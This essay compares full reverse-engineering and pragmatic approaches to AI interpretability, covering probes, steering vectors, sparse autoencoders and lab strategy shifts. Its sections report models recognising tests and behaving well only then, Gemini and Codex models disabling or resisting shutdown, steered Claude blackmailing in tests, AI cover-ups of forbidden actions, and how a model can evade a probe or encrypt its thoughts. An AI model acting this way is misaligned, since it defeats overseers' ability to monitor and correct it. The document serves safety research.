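# Full reverse engineering or concrete safety tasks: two strategies for interpretability research

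## What does each strategy try to do?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, the learned programs behind today's AI systems. Engineers design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the network does its job well, rather than writing the network's rules by hand. Developers can do this without understanding the resulting mechanisms, and in almost all cases they don't understand them, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 29-author review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025).

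Researchers have followed two strategies for closing that gap. Ambitious interpretability, or full reverse engineering, aims to understand a network's mechanisms completely. Pragmatic interpretability picks problems for their safety value and measures progress on concrete tasks. The split became public in December 2025, when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from the ambitious strategy to the pragmatic one. Anthropic's team, which had worked towards full understanding for years, has also changed its priorities over the past year, as Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

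### From tokens to activations

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A table assigns each token in the model's vocabulary a long list of numbers, called its embedding. "The cat sat" enters as three lists, one for each position. These lists pass through a stack of blocks, each with two layers. The first, the attention layer, has several attention heads that carry information from one position to another. For example, a head might copy to the position of "sat" the information that the subject is a cat. The second layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately.

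Neither layer overwrites the list. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back, so the list at a position works as a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a set of notes on a 2021 paper that gave the field much of its vocabulary, writes the steps in roughly this form:

x₀ = W_E t

x₁ = x₀ + Σ h(x₀)

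x₂ = x₁ + m(x₁)

Here t is the token, W_E the embedding table, h an attention head (the sum runs over all heads in the layer) and m the MLP. After the last block, one more matrix turns the final list into a score for every possible next token. The model uses those scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it turns an input into an output. Its weights, by contrast, are set during training and stay the same for every input. Researchers who have the model can record every activation, but nobody can tell what a list of several thousand numbers represents just by looking at it.

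The smallest unit a researcher might try to interpret is a neuron, a single hidden unit in an MLP layer. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The simplest such function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation, a single number for each token.

Researchers would like to read a network's features, the properties of the input that it represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the word for anything from a curve in an image to a particular famous person, and they acknowledge that it is hard to define satisfactorily. They think of a feature as a direction in the space of activations. The standard illustration comes from word embeddings, where the list of numbers for "king", minus the list for "man", plus the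 list for "woman", roughly equals the list for "queen". If networks work this way throughout, an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. Sharkey and colleagues report good evidence that some concepts are directions, but also counterexamples in some models to the claim that all of them are.

Some neurons stand for roughly one feature, but others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a well-known neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Older language models seemed full of polysemantic neurons. When researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them. *Superposition is not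 "just" neuron polysemanticity* uses this figure to show the size of the problem.

That essay's main point is that polysemanticity is something researchers observe, while superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. Under this hypothesis, networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but stored more when each feature was rare.

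Rarity matters because features that share space can be misread when they occur together. If five features are assigned directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle, a feature present at strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on the two directions further round. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes the false readings and leaves the true one at 0.69. But if two features on either side of a third occur together, their sum points along the third feature's direction, so the network registers the absent feature and misses the two that are present. If features seldom coincide, the extra storage is worth these errors.

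Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how far their results apply to real networks, but the hypothesis still shaped most of the field's tools. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for it.

Complete reverse engineering also requires knowing how features and neurons work together. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a particular behaviour. *Zoom In* (2020) popularised the idea, claiming that one can find meaningful algorithms in a network by studying the connections between its neurons. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* gives the simple example of a cat feature that fires only if features for whiskers, a tail and triangular ears all fire in earlier layers. One neuron can do this. If each input is 0 or 1, the neuron adds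 the three inputs, subtracts 2 and sets negative results to zero, so it outputs 1 when all three features fire and 0 otherwise.

### The basic tools

Both strategies use the same few tools. Suppose a model's activations consist of only two numbers. A researcher records them on two prompts that look like safety tests, getting (4, 1) and (6, 3), and on two prompts from ordinary use, getting (0, 1) and (2, 3).

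A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the products and compares the total with a threshold. In this example the first number alone separates the groups, so the probe can ignore the second and flag anything above 3. Probes need little extra compute, because the model has already computed the activations. However, they find only correlations. If every test prompt in the training data happened to be long, the probe might have learned to detect length. Even if a probe detects the right property, the model may not use that property for anything.

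To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change its activations. A steering vector is a direction that they add to or subtract from activations to change the model's behaviour. They usually compute it by taking the mean activation on one set of prompts and subtracting the mean on a contrasting set. Here the means are (5, 2) for tests and (1, 2) for ordinary use, so the steering vector is (4, 0). Subtracting it from the test activation (6, 3) gives (2, 3), the same activation the model computed on one of the ordinary prompts. Researchers subtract the vector at one or more layers while the model runs and check whether its answers change. In practice, they have to tune the strength, because too large a change garbles the text.

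In ablation, a researcher removes part of a network and checks what breaks. The researcher can set the first number to zero, turning (6, 3) into (0, 3), or replace it with its average over all four prompts, giving (3, 3). The average is often the better choice because zero may be a value that never occurs in normal operation. A related method, activation patching, copies in the value from another prompt. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher runs a model on "the capital of France is" but inserts activations from the same sentence about Italy. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, those activations carried the information about which country it was. A null result is harder to interpret. A component can matter even though removing it changes little, because other parts of the network sometimes compensate.

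Probes and steering vectors both need a researcher who already knows what to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to do without. An SAE is a second model that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. It has two parts. The encoder takes in an activation x and produces a strength fᵢ for every feature on the list, most of them zero. The decoder holds one direction dᵢ for each feature, and it multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results (usually with a constant term, left out here) to get a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both parts so as to make the following loss small over a great many activations:

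L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, which pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty.

If x = (3, 4) and the SAE's three directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), it could reconstruct x perfectly by using the first two at strengths 3 and 4, or only the third at strength 5. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 for the first option and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the second, so training favours the description with one feature. The loss is lower still if the SAE slightly understates that feature. At strength 4.95, the error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.495, for a total of 0.4975. If λ were 10 or more, the loss would be lowest with every feature switched off.

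Designers usually fix the length of the decoder's directions because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. Some later versions replace the penalty with a cap on how many features can be active at once.

The loss rewards short, accurate descriptions and has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that the features in these descriptions are the ones the network itself works with. A person or another model still has to label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most, and a plausible label can be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case where human annotators gave the same directions in a language model very different meanings depending on which dataset the passages came from.

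### Two ideas of success

The founding analogy for the ambitious strategy is turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. The 2021 transformer paper makes this comparison in a passage quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). Sharkey and colleagues break the work into three steps: splitting the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing whether the hypothesis predicts the network's behaviour. If it doesn't, the researcher has to redo either the split or the hypothesis.

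*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a late-2025 essay by an OpenAI interpretability researcher writing in a personal capacity, has no watertight definition of full understanding but proposes two kinds of tests for measuring it. To test an explanation of a feature, researchers describe in words when the feature activates, predict its activations from the description alone, substitute the predictions for the real values, and check whether the network still performs as well. To test a circuit's faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the network really computes, they keep the circuit, replace everything outside it with average values, and check whether the behaviour survives. Averaging over general text makes this test harder than averaging over prompts for the task, because the task average preserves whatever those prompts have in common. Causal scrubbing is a stricter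 test still, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. According to the essay, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics the researcher can devise, and progress means getting respectable scores on harder and harder versions.

All of these measures compare an explanation with a network, but none measures whether anyone is safer, which is where the pragmatic strategy starts. In Google DeepMind's version, a team first names a goal that would matter for the safety of future AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the team picks a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. Success on a good proxy would change the team's mind about whether it was getting closer to the goal.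 The team then tries the simplest methods available, such as changing the prompt or training a probe, and builds something more elaborate only if those fail. The simple methods serve as baselines that any new method has to beat on the same task.

This strategy allows open exploration, but Google DeepMind's team aims to limit it to about two weeks. After that, the researcher should find a proxy task that can confirm the insight, or move on. The danger is that a team gets good at the proxy task and neglects the actual goal. Google DeepMind's own example is a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now."

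The same work can succeed by one standard and fail by the other. An SAE that reconstructs activations more accurately than its predecessor is progress by the ambitious standard. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on such improvements, then found that it could not say what a lower error was useful for. It now wants researchers to judge even full reverse engineering by how much it helps with tasks.

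### One question, two answers

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model that detects a test may behave well only during the test. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that frontier models are getting better at detecting tests.

If a model playing an office assistant in a test came across evidence of fraud, a researcher pursuing full reverse engineering would try to trace the whole mechanism behind its response. She would split the activations into features and perhaps find one that fires on contrived scenarios. She would look for what activates that feature, such as a placeholder name or an email that turns up too conveniently, and for the components that read it and raise the scores of cautious replies. Then she would remove everything outside this circuit to see whether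 the behaviour persists, and predict what happens on prompts she has not tried. If the explanation held up, she could answer questions outside the original project, such as whether the model handles "this is fiction" and "this is a test" by the same route.

Her pragmatic colleague looks for an intervention that changes the test result. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Google DeepMind uses the case as its main example. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because it recognised the tests and chose the most ethical option. Anthropic's researchers built a steering vector for evaluation awareness and subtracted it while the model ran, which raised the rate to roughly 8%. The best-performing vector came from a single contrasting pair of prompts, and the researchers' understanding of what was happening inside the model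 was very incomplete.

This is useful to anyone who has to decide whether to release a model, and it arrived in time for the decision. But it shows less than it seems to. Subtracting the vector could also raise the rate of bad behaviour by weakening the model's general tendency to refuse, and Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of the method. One natural check is to subtract a random vector of the same length and see whether that has the same effect. Even if it doesn't, the experiment shows only that something along this direction affected the behaviour. The ambitious researcher would still need to find out how the model recognises a test, and whether it has a second way of doing so that the vector doesn't affect, which may take years.

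In practice few people work at either extreme. Sharkey and colleagues adopt a definition of understanding that allows for both strategies, since it covers using knowledge of a network's mechanisms either to predict its behaviour or to achieve some other practical goal with it. Google DeepMind calls full reverse engineering "one bet among several" and does not ask anyone to stop pursuing it. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubts that any human could hold all the detail of a large model, and asks why the work shouldn't be called pragmatic if its aim shrinks to answers that are merely more robust than those of the alternatives.

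The two strategies also share tools. SAEs came out of the hope for complete decomposition, and pragmatic teams still use them to find things they did not think to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that is even harder to classify. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models, one that turns an activation into text and one that turns the text back into an activation. It is trained to reconstruct activations, much like an SAE, but Anthropic used it before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 to find cases in which the model took a situation for a test and did not mention it. The two strategies are best thought of as the ends of a range, and a project's place on it depends less on the tool than on what result the researchers would call a success.

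### Three safety uses

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on 25 expert interviews, divides the oversight of AI systems by when it happens: before deployment, during operation and after an incident. We compare the two strategies on three safety uses that follow this division, with repair added to the last.

Auditing means examining a model before release for flaws that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal. Researchers have no list of a real model's flaws to check their findings against, so they often practise on a model organism, a model they have deliberately trained to have a known flaw. In an auditing game, investigators who have not been told the flaw try to find it. The natural way to test an interpretability tool is to compare how often investigators succeed with it and how often equally skilled investigators succeed without it.

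Monitoring means watching a model while it works, so that people or automatic safeguards can step in. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. White-box methods use its internals. Many systems combine the two. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes one that OpenAI runs on its own internal traffic. It starts with probes on activations, then brings in a reviewing model and investigating agents, and ends with a human response. A monitor has to catch most of the bad cases, raise few false alarms, and use little enough compute to run all the time. It also has to add something to what a reader of the chain of thought would notice.

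Debugging means finding out why a model did something unwanted and correcting the cause. Lindsey lists recent cases at Anthropic that called for it, including attempts by AI systems to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. An explanation is useful if it identifies a change to the training data or the model that stops the behaviour without damaging the model's other behaviour. The baseline is what engineers would do without looking at the model's internals, which is usually to read the transcripts, guess at the cause and retrain.

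## Why do researchers disagree about which to pursue?

Researchers on both sides think that fully understanding a network would have some value. They disagree about whether they can do it in time for it to matter, and about how they would know they were getting closer.

### What the teams have said

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay that describes a race between interpretability and the growing power of AI models. According to Longterm Wiki, he also set a goal for Anthropic to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In principle a company could meet that goal without knowing how most of a model works, since a detector can be accurate without explaining anything. But Anthropic's interpretability team was still pursuing this pragmatic goal mainly through the ambitious strategy of splitting models into parts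 and describing how the parts interact.

Google DeepMind's team gave up on full reverse engineering on 1 December 2025, in a statement by eight researchers. One of them, Neel Nanda, presented it the next day in a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team was disappointed by the progress of this work, including its own, and saw several persistent obstacles. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) still reconstructed activations with large errors. Networks partly compensate when a researcher removes a component, which makes the results of the experiment harder to interpret. Models also now write long chains of thought, choosing each token partly at random and then processing it as input. To explain an answer that took thousands of tokens, a researcher has to account for the text as well as the activations, and most of the field's tools cover only a single pass through the network.

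Four days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the personal essay whose tests for features and circuits were discussed earlier. Gao thinks researchers have made plenty of progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, and that others were too quick to declare the ambitious strategy dead. Gao grants that full understanding may be impossible, and therefore calls the strategy a big bet, but thinks the purpose of research is to make such bets.

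In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has also shifted substantially over the past year, towards work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing. Models have also caused incidents, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, and investigating these often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted. In addition, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text looks tractable. The team still does some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training. It does not yet consider its monitoring tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which leaves it well short of Amodei's target for 2027.

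Two of the teams that knew the ambitious strategy best have now cut back on it, which is some evidence against it. It is weaker evidence about the strategy's long-run value, because a company that has to explain last month's incident will want tools that work this year, regardless of how useful full understanding might be in 2035. But Google DeepMind's team denies that it changed course to prove itself useful to Google, and says it has a lot of autonomy.

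### Proxy tasks at work

Google DeepMind's process is roughly to name a goal, find a proxy task for it, limit the time spent exploring and try the simplest methods first. Two student projects that the team supervised are examples of this process.

The first began with a goal, which was to keep a model from learning a misleading cue during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The usual remedy is better data, but sometimes nobody can remove the cue. For example, a very capable model might notice hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang set out to fine-tune a model on data in which every example contains the cue, and to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. Several ideas failed, but they succeeded by finding the directions in the model's activations that correspond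 to the unwanted concept and deleting them during training. They could test whether the finished model had learned the cue, so nobody had to agree on what those directions "really" meant.

The second project began with curiosity. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length. They took transcripts from a reasoning model and measured, token by token, how far its predictions differed from those of the base model it came from. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which in one common form is

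D = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

where p(v) is the probability that the reasoning model gives to the next token v, q(v) is the base model's probability for it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the models agree exactly, D is zero. If the reasoning model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.5 and the base model gives it 0.01, then D is about 1.6 (using natural logarithms and lumping all other tokens together).

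Most tokens showed little difference. The large differences were at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back to check its work. When the researchers had the base model continue from "Wait", it did so fairly well, which suggested that it could already backtrack but was bad at judging when to. They only then looked for a task to test this. They had the base model write the answer, used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack, and triggered the backtracking with a steering vector. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which is much better evidence for their explanation than a pattern in a plot.

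A researcher who has no such task when time runs out may extend the limit, but Google DeepMind recommends doing so only once. The team prefers exploring frontier models. It holds work on toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, and model organisms to a higher standard, because such work can too easily end up explaining quirks that larger models don't share.

### Knowledge that outlasts the model

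Gao's plan is to understand those small models first and then work up to larger ones. A researcher who fully understood GPT-1, a language model from 2018, would learn a lot about how to understand GPT-2, and might find motifs that recur in every later model. Even a method that can never scale to frontier models could be an essential step in this plan.

The plan is based on the first main argument for the ambitious strategy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, will probably be very different from today's models, so safety researchers need knowledge that will still apply to it. Gao compares the alternative to fixing broken software by changing settings until it runs. The fix may last for years or fail the next day, and the person who made it can't tell which. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to see which changes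 to the model would break it.

Google DeepMind's team expects more continuity between current and future systems. It thinks that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will resemble current language models fairly closely. If AGI comes late and looks different, it is hard to predict which current research will transfer, and much of what the field studies hasn't transferred well so far. The team does see a case for studying topics that have stayed relevant across many architectures, such as superposition. But Cammarata thinks the field misread the classic evidence for superposition.

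The Google DeepMind team also thinks that knowing which methods worked on a model will remain useful after the model itself is obsolete, which it expects to happen within a year. When two of its students found SAE features that track whether a model knows facts about a person or place, the team valued the result less as a finding about hallucination than as evidence that SAEs can turn up things nobody was looking for.

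That is a fair answer as long as the methods still apply. In a companion post, however, the Google DeepMind team expects developers to move eventually from models that reason in words to models that reason in vectors, which hold far more information than tokens. Reading the chain of thought, the simplest and often the best pragmatic method, would then stop working. The team gives high priority to finding a replacement, but it doubts that today's experimental vector-reasoning models are a good proxy for later ones. When the available proxy tasks are that poor, it generally advises waiting for better models to study. Waiting is sensible if the new models arrive well before they are dangerous. Otherwise, advocates of the pragmatic strategy will have little ready for a change they predicted, and Gao's worry looks justified.

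### The debugger and the dilemma

The second argument for full understanding is that it could distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour. Programmers often hunt for a bug by adding lines that print a few values, but each run gives them only a little information, and the picture they build from it can be wrong. A debugger lets them pause the program and look at everything, and they immediately discover mistaken assumptions they hadn't noticed making. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would do the same for AI. It would help most when outward behaviour can't show which explanation is right, as with a model that is scheming (pursuing its own aims while pretending to cooperate).

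Google DeepMind has an example in which the print statements were enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The team read the chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused about which of two instructions came first. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They never needed to open it up. (The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist even then.)

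The team acknowledges, though, that the Gemini case was easy, because the model's reasoning was readable and pointed to the right answer. Gao has in mind a model that hides its reasons. For such cases, Google DeepMind has narrowed the question to whether a particular harmful act was deliberate, and it collects evidence for and against. It doesn't try to prove that a model is aligned, which would mean ruling out a hidden plan anywhere in the network. The team thinks interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise, so it picks questions that don't require completeness. This approach can only be used after someone has caught the model doing something harmful.

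The commenter on Gao's essay who doubted that anyone could hold all the detail of a large model also has a second objection to the analogy. Even a person with unlimited time, who had to hold in mind only the detail relevant to each question, couldn't be sure of an answer without also showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. The commenter used to hope that researchers could at least get more robust answers than pragmatic methods give, but has lost confidence, partly because networks compensate for damage and contain "negative heads", attention heads that work against the answer other heads are promoting. The commenter concludes that full understanding is out of reach and that research with the more modest aim might as well be called pragmatic.

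This dilemma also affects the argument about future models, because researchers can use a partial explanation to foresee a failure only if the failure lies in the part of the model it covers.

Still, the dilemma is a stronger objection to the phrase "full understanding" than to the research itself. Gao doesn't require anyone to hold a whole model in mind, and an explanation could pass the essay's proposed tests even if it filled a library. There are also many degrees of understanding between knowing everything and knowing a few useful facts. Another commenter, a mathematician, wonders whether researchers might cover all the relevant inputs with small regions, each with its own mechanistic explanation, even if no single explanation covers them all. That would be far more than anyone has now. For safety, the hard part would then be recognising when an input falls in a region nobody has explained.

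Another option is to have AI, rather than people, do the interpreting. Jacob Steinhardt of the research lab Transluce proposed this in December 2025, in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, as a third position between the two camps. Steinhardt agrees with the pragmatic side that research should be grounded in measurable behaviour, and with the ambitious side that networks build their computations out of simpler parts, but finds complete bottom-up understanding too indirect and perhaps impossible. The proposal is to train AI assistants to interpret networks, so that interpretation improves with data and computing power, as other AI abilities have. Google DeepMind is also keen on models that take in activations and produce explanations in ordinary language, and the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic uses are of this kind. All of these approaches shift the question of trust from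 the model to its interpreter. Even a fluent explanation still needs checking, and researchers would have to check it with the same tests and tasks that the two camps already argue about.

### Knowing whether it works

Both sides say that research without feedback drifts. They disagree about which feedback to believe.

Google DeepMind's view comes from the year it spent lowering the reconstruction error of SAEs without knowing what the lower error was good for. The team had hoped SAEs would make any activation readable, but after six months it had learned little about whether they could. It learned more from trying SAEs on actual tasks, mostly by finding that its expectations were wrong. It had expected classifiers built on SAE features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they generally didn't.

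Gao thinks the field needs better metrics. The metrics for features and circuits have flaws, but so do the metrics for AI capabilities, and capabilities have advanced very fast. Every current technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics, which Gao takes as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve before it reaches the limits of its metrics.

A score of zero for everyone may be accurate, but researchers can't use it to choose their next step, because it doesn't distinguish a promising method from a hopeless one. They have to work with weaker metrics and hope that progress on these leads to progress on the stronger ones, as SAE researchers hoped with reconstruction error. The comparison with capabilities is also less reassuring than it sounds, because interpretability has no customers who would notice if a more faithful circuit wasn't useful. A model that gets better at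 a coding benchmark usually gets better at writing code that someone wants, and customers soon notice if it doesn't.

Gao's metrics have an advantage over reconstruction error because they test an explanation and not just a compressed copy. But they also create an incentive problem. Few researchers want to write a paper that applies a stricter test to a circuit as complex as last year's, since the science is better but the result looks no more impressive. Gao proposes that the field value rigour much more highly.

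The two positions overlap because a proxy task can itself be about understanding. Google DeepMind's team accepts as a proxy task any falsifiable prediction that follows from an explanation, as long as what is being explained matters for safety. One of its favourite examples is the claim that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. If that is true, deleting the direction should make the model comply, and it does. The team won't accept a validation phrased entirely in interpretability's own terms. It gives more weight to "steering with this vector increases blackmail" than to a finding that some SAE feature is causally meaningful and seems, from the text that activates it, to represent evaluation awareness.

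Proxy tasks can mislead as well. Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, applies to them as much as to reconstruction error. Google DeepMind tells researchers to keep asking how they could succeed at their task without getting closer to their goal. One of its examples is a well-known auditing game, which it admires, where blinded researchers tried to discover a model's hidden goal. The researchers had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the winning solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. People investigating a real model with a hidden goal may not have such documents.

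According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey avoids this trap by using an objective task only as a final check. His small team at Anthropic first picks an interesting question and tries everything it can think of. The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, began with someone wondering what would happen if the model believed it was in real use. With the steering, the model blackmailed people more often in the tests. Researchers should not have aimed for that result, because if they had tried hundreds of vectors and kept the one that produced the most blackmail, they might simply have found a vector that causes blackmail. The test would then no longer measure how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Stopping the model from mentioning tests was the obvious intermediate target, but it was no better, because several vectors did this completely and had no effect on blackmail.

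In a second project, Christina Lu and her colleagues studied how a model internally represents "the Assistant", the character that a chatbot plays. They explored for a month or two without a clear goal before noticing that the direction along which their data varied most seemed to correspond to being more or less like the Assistant. They then settled on a task, which was to hold the model at the Assistant end and test whether it became harder to manipulate without losing ability. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have failed if it had started from a proxy task. It attributes the Anthropic team's success to good taste and to early access to new frontier models, where there is usually something interesting to find, and doubts that many other researchers have either advantage. If that is right, the two-week limit may suit researchers without those advantages, but it doesn't describe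 how discoveries happen in general.

### Curiosity and theories of change

Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objects to planning research around its expected impact. In a comment under Google DeepMind's statement, he argues that people who think in terms of theories of change (accounts of how work will lead to a better outcome), comparative advantage and payoffs within ten years will miss the most important discoveries, because these tend to come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out their theories.

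Google DeepMind's team anticipates a similar argument in its statement. It says undirected science may well produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to keep doing it, and it reports that its own members disagree about how much of it to do. But the team suspects that researchers already do more of this work than its value justifies, because they enjoy it. The examples of Newton and Darwin also can't show how often curiosity leads to discoveries, because the people whose curiosity led nowhere have been forgotten.

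Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who the team says was right about many of these points before it was, answered Ngo in the comments. Shah objected that Ngo wrote as though everyone agreed that incremental work can't substantially reduce the risk from AI, when many people reject that premise. Shah thinks the vast majority of progress in the world is incremental. Ngo replied by separating work that is mainly useful in politics, engineering that makes models safer, and science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He sees ambitious interpretability as an attempt at science. He thinks pragmatic interpretability is nominally engineering and may in practice drift into politics. For example, a project to stop models behaving differently in tests could end up producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. The Sonnet 4.5 work lends this some support,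 since the steering improved a measurement but didn't by itself make the model any safer.

After several more rounds, Ngo and Shah found that they really disagreed about how confident to be that AI safety work reduces risk. Ngo doesn't believe that everyone will die without a deep theory of intelligence, and puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%. But Ngo considers only two areas of AI safety robustly good, mechanistic interpretability and the mathematical study of agents, and can't tell whether most of the rest helps, harms or has no net effect. Shah thinks any group in the field, including scientists, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but still expects the work as a whole to reduce risk substantially.

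Shah also finds Ngo's combination of views odd, for a mathematical reason. If the chance of a good outcome follows a logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x stands for everything people do to improve the situation, then the slope of the curve is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.02 at p = 0.02. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain can therefore reasonably believe that small improvements achieve almost nothing, but someone who puts the chance near 50% should expect them to matter a good deal. Shah allows for exceptions, such as when people can barely tell which actions are improvements. That seems close to what Ngo thinks, so the real disagreement may be about how well researchers can judge the effects of their own work. Proxy tasks are meant to improve that judgement, but they measure success on a task, and Ngo's doubt is about what that success leads to.

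Another commenter countered that curiosity had driven most of the progress in AI until commercial motives took over, so it had helped to create the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that the field put this aside when deep learning offered metrics that were easier to improve. Ngo admitted that it is easy to make such a story fit after the fact.

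### When a tool becomes a training signal

The last argument for ambition comes from a commenter on Gao's essay, who points out that many pragmatic methods find a signal and then optimise against it, which can train the model to hide the signal.

The earlier example of two-number activations shows how. The probe looks only at the first number and flags anything above 3. Suppose that a model's activation is (5, 2) when it is about to cheat, and that developers add a penalty to its training whenever the probe fires. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating, or by cheating with an activation of (2, 5), which carries the same information in the number the probe ignores. Training adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the penalty, so the outcome depends on which change is easier to reach. The probe stops firing either way, so the developers can't tell from it which change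 they got.

Google DeepMind agrees that enough training pressure breaks every method of this kind. It is most hopeful about methods that only nudge a model towards one of two solutions, as in the project on misleading cues, because at some point learning the other solution becomes easier than evading the method.

Developers can also put less pressure on a signal by using it only to choose among trained models. If they train 20 versions and keep the one with the fewest alarms, that single choice provides at most about 4.3 bits of selection (log₂ 20), whereas training directly on the alarm applies pressure at every step. The commenter thinks choosing among versions slows the problem without removing it.

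Deeper understanding might hold up better. Developers who know why a model cheats can try to fix the cause, so they have less need to train against the symptom. The model may also have a harder time hiding its intention to cheat. In the example, a researcher who knows which later components act on that intention would see that they now read the second number. Another commenter on Gao's essay raises the extreme case of a model that encrypts its thoughts so that an overseer can't read them. Even then, the model would have to decode them somewhere to act on them, and a complete account of its mechanisms would include the decoder.

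This argument rests on principle, and nobody in the discussion offers an experiment to support it. It also overlooks that once researchers turn an explanation into a score and train on that score, the model can learn to get around it, however deep the explanation is. Developers protect a tool by keeping it out of training, and a pragmatic team can do that with a probe too. So the argument gives developers a strong reason to be careful with all their tools, but a weaker reason to prefer full reverse engineering.

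### Timelines and other premises

The defender of ambitious work who raised the problem of hidden signals would call a research programme promising if it could produce useful results after ten years, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour. Few researchers are sure they have ten years. Google DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about that time, and particularly values results within two to five years, because it thinks AGI could arrive that soon and considers those scenarios the most important to influence.

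A rough comparison of the two strategies depends on three estimates. Let T be the chance that there is enough time for the ambitious programme, S the chance that it succeeds given the time, and V the value of success, measured in units of what the same effort would achieve if spent on pragmatic work. The ambitious programme is the better bet when T × S × V is greater than 1. If T is 0.3 and S is 0.2, success would have to be worth about 17 times as much as the pragmatic alternative. Automation matters so much to the ambitious case because it could raise T. If AI agents did enough of the research to double T, success would have to be worth only about 8 times as much. These numbers are only illustrative, but two people who agree about every experiment so far can still choose differently because they estimate T, S or V differently.

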